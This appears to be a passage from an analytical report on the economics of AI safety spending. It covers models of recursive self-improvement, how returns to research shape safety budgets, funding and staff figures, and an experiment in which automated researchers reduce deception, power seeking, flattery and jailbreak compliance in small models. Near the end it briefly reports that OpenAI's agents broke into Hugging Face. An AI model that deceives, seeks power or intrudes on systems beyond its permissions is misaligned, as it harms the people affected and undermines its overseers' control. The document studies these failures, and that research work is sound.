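Jones's model also shows how bottlenecks change the condition for acceleration. A 1 per cent improvement in machines speeds up research by s per cent, where s is the share of research spending that goes on machines. The model has constant returns to the research budget, so λ is 1. If machines improve in step with A, growth accelerates when s + φ > 1, instead of when 1 + φ > 1. If s is a third, φ must exceed 0.67. As machines get better at a fixed set of tasks, s shrinks, because a larger share of spending goes to the people who do the remaining tasks. Progress can keep accelerating only if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough to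 offset this fall in s.

To estimate how strong the bottlenecks are in practice, Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. As far as they could tell, it was negative in all of them, and it was about −1 in the typical field. But those estimates come from differences between the people in a team, not from differences in machines. Jones also points out that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that speeding up a few tasks achieves little. It is weaker evidence about a system that could take over most of the tasks in a field at once, as might happen in software or pure mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking.

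The multiples in the table are also immediate gains, before knowledge has had time to grow. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls back as the field advances, so a single jump in AI ability has a smaller effect in the long run.

### Measuring the feedback in AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to find out whether AI research already meets a version of the condition. They start from Jones's 1995 model and break the feedback into three steps. More research effort produces better algorithms, which produce more capable AI models, which add to research effort. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result from a 1 per cent change in the cause. If the three elasticities multiply to more than 1, AI progress accelerates without any increase in human researchers or chips. The first elasticity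 is λ/(1−φ), the long-run return to research. In the simple case where research effort rises in proportion to A, the other two multiply to 1, and the test reduces to λ + φ > 1.

For the first step, Cunningham and his colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, so algorithmic efficiency triples. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year, so the long-run return is about 1. For the second step, they measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. A 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. Progress then accelerates if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

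Cunningham and his colleagues have almost no direct evidence on the third step, but they make a rough estimate. Models from the company Anthropic gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and his colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

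This conclusion is sensitive to the other inputs. One estimate they list is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the long-run return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, so a true fourfold gain in productivity would be enough. A twofold gain would give about 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold on either estimate. The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

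Bottlenecks could weaken the feedback at several points. AI companies need chips to test ideas as well as to train the final product, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power for work other than final training runs. If more AI researchers need more experiments, a shortage of chips will slow them down. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental computing power, but their results were inconclusive. Some improvements to algorithms also work only in training very large models, so better software may achieve little with a fixed stock of chips.

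An experiment by METR gives more direct evidence of diminishing marginal returns. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to spending on human researchers declined much more slowly. The experiment covered only one task, and the curve for the agents came from one run, but the result is what one would expect if current systems are good at finding easy improvements and poor at finding harder ones.

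Sales could relieve some of the shortages, since more capable models bring in more money for companies to spend on chips and data. This adds a second feedback loop to the one through algorithms, so AI progress could accelerate even if the first loop is too weak to cause that alone. Building data centres and power stations takes time, and Cunningham and his colleagues expect the second loop to be slower.

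They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. They think near-term acceleration is more likely in work whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A researcher can check whether a model trains faster by timing it, but much safety research concerns how a system will behave in situations nobody has tested, which is hard to check. AI could therefore speed up research that makes systems more capable more than research that makes them safe.

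## How the returns to safety research decide whether a large budget pays

Safety research protects people only if it removes a danger before it causes harm, so a funder has to estimate how likely a given budget is to solve the problem in time. Nobody can roughly estimate what it would take to control AI systems more capable than people, because nobody has solved a similar problem before. A more familiar project, such as giving every child a laptop, would be expensive, but anyone could work out its rough cost.

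### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason about such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumes that each problem takes a fixed amount of resources to solve, which he calls its difficulty, and that anything less achieves nothing. He also assumes that the funder doesn't know the difficulty, even roughly. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that this is true if the funder wouldn't give more than a 30 per cent probability to the difficulty falling within any particular tenfold range.

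He then treats every tenfold range between the lowest and highest plausible cost as equally likely. Suppose solving an AI safety problem could cost anywhere from $100 million to $1 trillion. That span contains four tenfold ranges, so each has a probability of 25 per cent. Each tenfold rise in total spending therefore adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5.

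In symbols, let L be the lowest plausible cost, H the highest and z total spending so far. The chance that z is enough is

ln(z ÷ L) ÷ ln(H ÷ L),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is why economists call such returns logarithmic. The chance that the next dollar completes the solution is the slope of this curve:

1 ÷ (z × ln(H ÷ L)).

In the example, ln(H ÷ L) is about 9.2. Raising the budget from $1 billion to $2 billion adds as much to the chance of success as raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion, so each dollar of the larger increase adds a hundredth as much on average.

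### A worked budget

Suppose a solution would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction for a country of 330 million people, about the population of the United States. At $10 million per life, avoiding certain extinction is worth $3,300 trillion to this country, so the solution is worth $33 trillion. The benefit of the next dollar is $33 trillion multiplied by the chance that this dollar completes the solution.

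| Total spending | Chance of success | Benefit of the next dollar, budget fixed in advance | Benefit of the next dollar if the problem is still unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 25% | $3,600 | $4,800 |
| $10 billion | 50% | $360 | $720 |
| $100 billion | 75% | $36 | $140 |
| Just under $1 trillion | Almost 100% | $3.60 | (see below) |

The last column is for a funder who would recognise a solution and stop paying. After spending $10 billion without success, this funder can rule out the two cheapest bands. Each of the other two then has a probability of 50 per cent instead of 25, so the next dollar is worth twice as much. The benefit climbs steeply as spending nears $1 trillion, but this is an artefact of the model's assumption that a solution can't cost more than that.

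Much safety research is hard to check, so researchers may not know when they have solved the problem. If nobody can tell, spending continues after that point, and the third column is the better guide.

Even the trillionth dollar passes the test in this example. With logarithmic returns, each 1 per cent increase in spending lowers the risk by the same amount, here about 11 in a million, which is worth about $36 billion to this country. Under the spending rule, spending should therefore rise until 1 per cent of it equals $36 billion. That total would be $3.6 trillion, well above the highest plausible cost of the solution.

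But the example assumes that enough money is certain to solve the problem. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the problem can be solved at all, however much is spent, every benefit in the third column falls by a factor of ten.

| Chance that money can solve the problem | Benefit of the next dollar at $1 billion | Benefit of the next dollar at $100 billion | Budget at which the next dollar buys $1 of benefit |
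| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $3,600 | $36 | None within the range |
| 10% | $360 | $3.60 | $360 billion |
| 1% | $36 | $0.36 | $36 billion |
| 0.1% | $3.60 | $0.04 | $3.6 billion |

The best budget is proportional to this chance. If the chance is below about 1 in 36,000, no budget in the range is worthwhile. The same arithmetic applies to a funder who is sure that money could remove part of the risk but doubts that it could remove the rest. A mitigable share of 10 per cent gives the figures in the second row.

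Failure is also evidence that the problem may be insoluble. Suppose a funder initially sees a 50 per cent chance that money can solve it, then spends $100 billion without success. The chance falls to 20 per cent, and the next dollar buys about $29 of benefit instead of $140.

The highest plausible cost matters much less. If it were $100 trillion instead of $1 trillion, there would be six bands instead of four, and the benefit of the next dollar at $1 billion would fall only from $3,600 to $2,400. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt points out that guesses about how much more work a problem needs rarely change the answer by more than a factor of ten or so, because they enter through a logarithm. He makes exceptions for problems that are probably impossible, such as a perpetual motion machine, and for those certain to need a very long effort,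 such as sending people to other stars. A mistake about the lowest plausible cost can also be serious. If that cost is really $10 billion, the first $10 billion buys no chance of success.

### From one problem to a whole field

AI safety research covers many problems, and Cotton-Barratt argues in *Theory behind logarithmic returns* that a field like this will often have roughly logarithmic returns too. Suppose a field has ten problems costing $1 million each, ten costing $10 million and ten costing $100 million, and the expensive ones are no more valuable than the cheap ones. Researchers who start with the cheapest need $10 million for the first ten solutions, another $100 million for the next ten and another $1 billion for the last ten. Each roughly tenfold rise in total spending buys the same benefit.

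The result doesn't depend much on how well researchers choose their problems. Cotton-Barratt also modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5 per cent harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. After 1,000 units of effort, the next unit achieved about a quarter as much as it had after 200 units. Under logarithmic returns, it would have achieved a fifth as much.

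Some evidence from real fields fits logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources devoted to science grow exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved each year in the United States has stayed roughly constant despite exponentially rising spending. He also cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature fields but square-root returns in new ones. Spending ten times as much divides the value of the next dollar by about three under square-root returns, compared with ten under logarithmic returns. If AI safety is still a young field, the logarithmic model may understate what a larger budget would achieve. However, Wagner-Döbler's study counted leading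 contributors to each field, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that this is a good measure of progress.

For some safety work, such as running an established safety test on each new AI model, returns may be roughly constant. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the similar example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where the cost is roughly proportional to the amount removed. Returns can also be worse than logarithmic. If some ideas are many orders of magnitude more promising than others and researchers can tell which, they use up the best ones early and progress approaches a ceiling, as *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* explains.

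The argument for a whole field also fails if one problem matters far more than the rest. If most of the extinction risk from AI comes from systems that hide their aims, solving every other problem leaves most of the risk. A funder who believes this should go back to the single-problem model.

### Duplicated work

So far the examples have measured effort in dollars. When a programme of fixed length grows, some of the extra researchers may repeat each other's work. A duplication exponent (λ) below 1 represents this overlap. Doubling the budget then multiplies useful effort by 2^λ, and the increase in the chance of success is λ times what it would be without duplication.

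If λ is 0.5, each doubling of spending adds about 3.8 percentage points instead of 7.5, and each tenfold rise adds 12.5 points instead of 25. If the first $100 million is equally productive in both cases, a $1 trillion budget has a 50 per cent chance of success instead of near certainty. The curve stays logarithmic, and an extra dollar on a $1 billion budget still buys about $1,800 of benefit.

The same calculation applies when λ is above 1, meaning that research has increasing returns to scale. If λ is 1.1, each doubling of the budget adds about 8.3 percentage points. But each doubling costs twice as much as the one before, so each extra dollar still adds less than the last.

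### Programmes that achieve nothing at first

Every problem in Cotton-Barratt's model has a threshold below which spending is useless, and the returns are smooth only because the funder doesn't know where that threshold is. A funder who knows that a programme needs a large initial investment faces a different decision.

Suppose researchers can't begin until they have a secure computing facility costing $5 billion. The further cost of a solution is equally likely to fall in any tenfold band from $100 million to $1 trillion, as before. Spending less than $5 billion produces no research, so the funder has to compare total costs and benefits.

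The table gives the best budget under each of two views about whether money can solve the problem at all, assuming the country builds the facility.

| Chance that money can solve the problem | Best total budget | Expected benefit | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | $8.6 billion | $12.8 billion | Build |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5.4 billion | $0.5 billion | Don't build |

The 1-in-1,000 programme fails the test on its first dollar but is worth $4.2 billion more than it costs. Testing a single dollar can also make a losing programme look worthwhile. Once the country has spent $5.2 billion on the 1-in-10,000 programme, the next dollar produces about $1.80 of benefit, but the programme as a whole loses almost $5 billion. A funder is right to spend the extra few hundred million dollars on research if the facility already exists, but nobody should build the facility for this purpose.

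This makes marginal reasoning harder to apply to large safety budgets than to small grants. A foundation adding $10 million to an active field can reasonably look at what similar grants have achieved, but a government considering a $10 billion programme has to estimate how much the whole programme would lower the risk, including through work that no small grant could fund.

### Working against a deadline

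For most research, a late solution is still useful. Cotton-Barratt values extra spending on nuclear fusion by how much sooner it would bring fusion power. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion, that success would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50 per cent chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22. If fusion arrives a year late, the world loses only a year of cheap power, but a method of controlling AI that arrives a year after extinction is useless. The $33 trillion in the worked budget is therefore available only if the money can produce results before the danger arrives.

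More money can't always speed up research. Suppose a solution needs eight stages of research, each taking a year because researchers have to see the results of one stage before they plan the next. If the danger is six years away, no budget is large enough to finish the work in time. Even if the danger is ten years away, a programme that starts three years from now will finish a year too late, however well funded it is.

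Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a numerical example for AI. A regulator wants to cap the monthly chance that people irreversibly lose control of AI, without delaying development more than 12 months beyond its normal 18-month schedule. Without safety research, the most capable system in this scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so researchers have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even if a company puts all of its computing power into safety, each halving takes almost three months, and the whole task takes about 17 months. Both limits can be met in the 30 months available only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes. That is a minimum, because the company also needs computing power to develop the system.

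Extra resources help little in these models. In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), quadrupling the share of computing power devoted to safety makes safety knowledge grow only 1.5 times as fast, equivalent to a λ of about 0.3. These productivity figures also rest on judgments, in this case those of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Spending now or later

A funder with a fixed sum also has to decide when to spend it. The main reason to wait, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, is that people can't see distant threats clearly. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary AI companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected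 value of the same research done later.

Other work is better done early. Finding out sooner that a field is heading in the wrong direction saves more effort, and people who are trained earlier can use their training for longer. An hour spent recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work by other people. Ord thought such work could plausibly be ten times as valuable if done early, so he recommended concentrating on it for the next decade and doing most of the specific research afterwards. He made an exception for research that must go through many stages, though he was less sure about this because the business examples he knew of involved delays of at most a couple of years.

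Ord's advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A funder who expects the danger within five years has much less reason to wait, because recruits need time to become useful and the threat is already easier to see. In his later essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world and that plans should account for this uncertainty.

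Uncertainty about when a danger will arrive can itself favour early work. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, recommends earlier work, other things being equal, because a risk might come early, returns diminish and more people will probably work on the problem later. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger arrives in five years, when the field will have spent $1 billion, and a 90 per cent chance that it arrives in twenty years, when the field will have spent $100 billion. Under the logarithmic model, an extra $1 million spent now helps a hundred times as much in the first case as in the second, and on average it raises the chance of success by about 12 in a million. If the funder waits until the early date has passed, the same $1 million adds only about 1 in a million.

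Ord's concerns could cancel this twelvefold advantage. If research today is worth a tenth as much as research later, because so much of it addresses the wrong problem, the two options are almost equal. If the funder can also double the money by investing it, waiting is better. So the case for spending early on a particular project depends mainly on how confident the funder is that the project addresses the right problem.

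Gan reaches a stronger conclusion in the earlier paper on dividing computing power between customers and safety, which is that a company should usually give safety a larger share early on than later, because safety knowledge protects every later AI system. Economic growth models that trade consumption against safety often imply the opposite, that a society should devote more of its resources to safety as it gets richer. The results differ partly because the danger in Gan's model ends after a development period of months, while in the growth models it can last for centuries.

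### When the danger grows too

The budget example assumed a fixed 1 per cent risk. Over longer periods, technology may create new dangers while also making people rich enough to pay for more protection. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models these opposing effects. It covers existential risk as a whole, not just extinction.

Their model uses a hazard rate, the chance per year that a catastrophe happens if it hasn't happened yet. With slightly different letters from theirs, the hazard rate h is

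h = k × A^α × u^β.

A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume. They consume a share u of that maximum and give up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning dangerous but profitable activities. The constant k sets the overall level of danger. The exponent α describes how quickly danger rises with technology, and β how quickly it falls when people consume a smaller share.

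Suppose that α is 1 and β is 2, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, and that a society that currently spends nothing on safety doubles its technology.

| Share consumed after the doubling | Consumption | Yearly danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | Doubles | Doubles |
| 71% | Rises by 41% | Stays the same |
| 50% | Stays the same | Halves |

A society can become safer without becoming poorer only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, even putting all of its growth into safety would not make it safer, and it would have to keep cutting consumption, eventually to nothing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is greater than α and also greater than 1, so that each further cut in consumption reduces the danger by less. If β is 2, giving up the first 10 per cent of consumption removes 19 per cent of the danger, and giving up another 10 per cent of the original consumption removes a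 further 17 per cent of the original danger.

Long-term survival also requires the hazard rate to fall quickly enough. At a constant 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 37 per cent, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is almost zero. If the hazard rate starts at 0.1 per cent and falls by 1 per cent of its level each year, the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 90 per cent.

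Whether a society chooses to make itself safe this quickly depends on how much people value extra consumption as they get richer. Economists describe this with a parameter γ, where doubling consumption divides the value of one more dollar by 2^γ. If γ is above 1, rich people gain so little from extra consumption that they give up more and more of it to protect their lives. The hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, and the society has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard rate never falls quickly enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end.

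Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this with a γ of 1.5 and technology growing at 2 per cent a year. In the long run, consumption then grows at only 0.8 per cent a year, and the hazard rate falls by 0.4 per cent a year. In their simulation, the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent today, keeps rising for roughly 25 years and then falls. The chance of long-term survival from today is about 65 per cent. They chose several inputs to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not a forecast.

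The model is less useful for setting a budget today, because a funder deciding on the next billion dollars needs to know how much the first dollars of safety spending achieve, and the model only assumes an answer. Under that assumption, the best policy in the simulation is to spend nothing on safety while the hazard rate is rising, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge is unappealing. They show that changing the assumption could justify early spending without affecting the long-run results, which depend on what safety spending achieves when people give up almost everything else.

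Critics have also questioned the link between danger and wealth. According to a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward*, Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model assumed that consumption drives the risk, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology. The 2024 version ties the hazard rate to technology, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe answers the criticism. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses two milder formulas, one in which exponential growth in consumption raises the hazard rate by only a fixed amount each year, and one in which the hazard rate never exceeds a ceiling.

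The speed of technological progress also matters. If danger comes from having a technology, faster progress can shorten the time people spend at each dangerous stage and make them rich enough to pay for safety sooner. In the latest version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero, which may be high. If danger comes from developing new technologies, they write that faster progress raises total risk when the hazard rate rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation (quoted in 2PM's *Strategy*, 2026, a business newsletter article).

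Even when danger comes only from having a technology, faster progress is safer only if safety keeps up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. The hazard rate is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of 1 + t, the total danger is finite and people may survive. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t)^1.5, the total danger is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI safety would resemble this example if AI greatly sped up the development of more capable systems while safety research still had to go through its stages one at a time.

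## What is known about the returns to AI safety spending

The models in the previous section depend on an assumed figure for how productive safety research is. Grant records and staff counts show how fast the field is growing, and a few programmes report what they achieved with their money. This evidence is patchy, but it narrows the plausible range for some of the models' assumptions.

### Money

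Older estimates of AI safety spending are far below current spending. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects several, including about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. The 2019 figure covers only the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with donations. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) still cites an estimate of about $50 million for 2020, taken from *The Economics of p(doom)*. The largest funder committed seven times that amount in August 2026 alone, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

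According to that post, the foundation committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety research, security and building up the field, and is expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Some of this money will pay for work in later years. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by a platform that itself makes grants, gives figures for 13 funders as of 1 November.

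| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | The foundation's own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target on a web page since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that includes other causes |
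| Astralis Foundation | Not given | $100 million | A target, with $60 million raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Published recommendations, mostly for AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million | Mixed |
| Total | $0.57 billion | $1.85 billion | |

The total counts some money twice because some of these funders give to others on the list. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is also higher than the foundation's own, since it includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general.

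The OpenAI Foundation figure is especially uncertain. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, but this covers everything from disease research to community programmes. Its work on "AI resilience" includes protecting young users and preparing for natural epidemics as well as making models safer. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, and by November it had not published a list of them. A more cautious total for 2026 is about $1.2 billion, which adds only that $130 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations to Coefficient Giving's $1 billion.

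Much more money could follow. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects $40 billion a year for all American philanthropy, and AI safety would get only part of it.

Government spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as countries including Britain, Canada and Australia set up institutes and grant programmes. Coefficient Giving's commitments have grown about sixfold since 2024, so philanthropy may be ahead again. Some programmes also mix government and private money. The British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, worth over £27 million, includes money from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and charities.

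S&P Global (2026) reports that companies building generative AI applications raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026. The philanthropic total for AI safety for the whole year is less than 1 per cent of that. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because companies also use investment to serve customers, not just for research, and the philanthropic total leaves out their own safety teams. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. It may also be widening. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year, while Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are growing roughly threefold.

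### People

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 of them in technical research and 500 in other work such as policy. The estimate for 2022 was 400. Both estimates come from lists of organisations, and the author was still adding organisations that readers had pointed out. The count probably also misses company employees who spend only part of their time on safety.

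Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026) reports a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people doing safety work among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3 per cent. The count included temporary fellows and people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, work that has little to do with extinction. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the figure was too low, but none of them supplied another. Anthropic said that safety work takes place across all its key teams.

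### What another dollar buys

The most concrete figures on results concern training programmes. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, estimates that one career change into AI safety costs $5,000 to $40,000. It also reports that 37 per cent of the people in a 2022 course run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact now work in the field full-time, though some of them would presumably have joined anyway. The wiki is not very reliable. It puts all philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving alone says it committed. A career change may also cost more today, since BlueDot now offers people moving into the field grants that generally start at $20,000 and go up to $200,000.

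Even rough figures help show which inputs matter. Suppose a programme spends $1 million on 25 career changes at $40,000 each, and half of the people would have joined the field anyway. The programme then increases a field of 1,100 by 12.5 people, or about 1.1 per cent. If each of them costs $200,000 a year to employ for five years, the total cost is $13.5 million, including the programme's $1 million.

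This estimate of the programme's value uses the country from the first section, with an extinction risk of 1 per cent and $1,000 trillion at stake, and assumes that 1 per cent more staff lowers the risk as much as 1 per cent more spending. The elasticity of risk to spending is a guess. If it is 0.001, the new people lower the risk by about 1.1 in ten million, which is worth about $114 million. If it is 0.0001, the benefit is about $11 million, which is less than the programme costs. Doubling the cost of training, which the programme can measure, would add only $1 million and would not change whether the benefit exceeds the cost in either case.

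The survey of 2,778 AI researchers described earlier asked how likely a catastrophe is, but not how much another $1 billion of safety spending would reduce that likelihood, which a funder also needs to know. Researchers could give an opinion on this, but they have no past cases to check it against.

Comparing grants with published research is also a poor way to measure returns. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has received about $1 million in grants but about 37 times the scientific attention that this amount would predict. Companies and universities probably paid for much of the work themselves, so the figure doesn't show that interpretability grants are 37 times as productive as others.

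Funders have better information about individual projects. Coefficient Giving says it has grown because its staff keep finding opportunities they are excited about, and that it still turns down good proposals to concentrate on the most important ones. These judgments deserve some weight because the staff have read the proposals. But grantmakers have a reason to think well of their own choices, and the post includes no estimate of how much any grant lowers the risk.

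Application figures also suggest that AI safety projects could put more money to use. Manifund reports that grantmaking.ai, a small programme, gave $1 million to 33 of 581 applicants in 2026. Its reviewers had endorsed 91, so a bigger budget would have paid for more work that they considered worthwhile. If they chose well, though, the next projects on the list were weaker than those they funded, so marginal returns were diminishing.

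The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34 million in grants in 2025 and $63 million in the main round of 2026. The number of grants rose by 31 per cent, and the average grant rose by 41 per cent, from about $390,000 to about $550,000. Larger grants might pay for larger projects or for the same projects at higher salaries.

### Limits on absorbing money

Higher salaries increase research only if they bring people into the field or keep them there. If a funder doubles its budget but half of the increase goes to people who would have done the same work for their old pay, research rises by at most about 50 per cent. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries so they can compete for talented people, which makes sense when AI companies are hiring from the same pool.

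The supply of people seems to be a constraint. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The staff estimates for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of about 40 per cent a year, and at that rate the field would take nearly seven years to grow tenfold. The number of experienced supervisors limits how much faster it can grow. If a field has 200 supervisors and each can train two newcomers over two years, it can train 400 people in that time. A larger budget won't change this unless the supervisors spend less time on their own research or someone finds a way to train people with less supervision.

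Funders can also recruit senior researchers from other fields. Coefficient Giving has approved $10 million for an institute, led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. These mathematicians already know how to do research but must still learn which problems matter.

Grantmakers are scarce too. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, so $1 billion works out to about $23 million per person. The foundation calls staff time the main limit on its growth and has shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the investigator, and Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. Faster decisions let good projects start sooner but leave less time to notice bad ones.

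Coefficient Giving argues for spending before the field is fully ready because organisations need time to hire and plan, which makes money worth more to them now than in two years. BlueDot, for example, grew from 6 to 20 people in six months and expects to reach about 50 over the next year. This argument is weaker if the money might run out. Stan points out that funding for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. An organisation that triples its staff while valuations are high may have to lay people off after a crash.

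Computing power is easier to buy than experience. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has committed computing power it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Access to the most advanced models is harder to buy, because the companies decide who may study them before release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help investigate. A foundation that pays for Redwood's staff still can't make OpenAI open its records.

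The supply of research questions is harder to judge. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) invites people to found organisations to tackle "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", with funding from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, evidently believes that capable founders are scarcer than problems. But an important problem becomes a good research question only when someone has an idea of how to make progress on it, and nobody knows how many of these problems meet that condition.

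### An experiment with automated researchers

AI systems that could do safety research would ease the shortage of people. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether such systems could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, power seeking, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, and following harmful instructions disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the automated researchers ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

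For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to fix the failure in a small, openly available model. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents shared their results but never saw the test questions. They were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

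Each method was scored on three to five tests by the share of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour that it closed. Its overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards methods that work on every test. With two tests, a method that closed 64 per cent of one gap and 4 per cent of the other would score 16 per cent, compared with 34 per cent under an ordinary average.

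For all ten failures, the best method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had not been trying to pass, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models trained with the chosen methods behaved better than the untrained models in almost every case.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas on seven of the failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour and each person $150. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding the chips used in training, while one person working for the maximum of eight hours cost $1,200.

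The comparison favours the agents because they tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the people had to submit an idea without testing it. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winner is. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on the model's other abilities, so the agents had little to beat. Chen and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers. The experiment is good evidence that cheap trial and error can beat an untested suggestion from an experienced person, but it doesn't show how the agents would compare with people who had the same chance to experiment.

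For this kind of work, spending on computing can already replace much staff time. But buying more agents may have diminishing marginal returns, because they tend to produce the same ideas. On flattery, 98 per cent of the proposed methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking 95 per cent did. Sharing results seems to help. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's findings, the score on flattery fell from 23 to 17 per cent, though they ran each version only once. The duplication exponent in the research production function may therefore depend heavily on how automated researchers coordinate.

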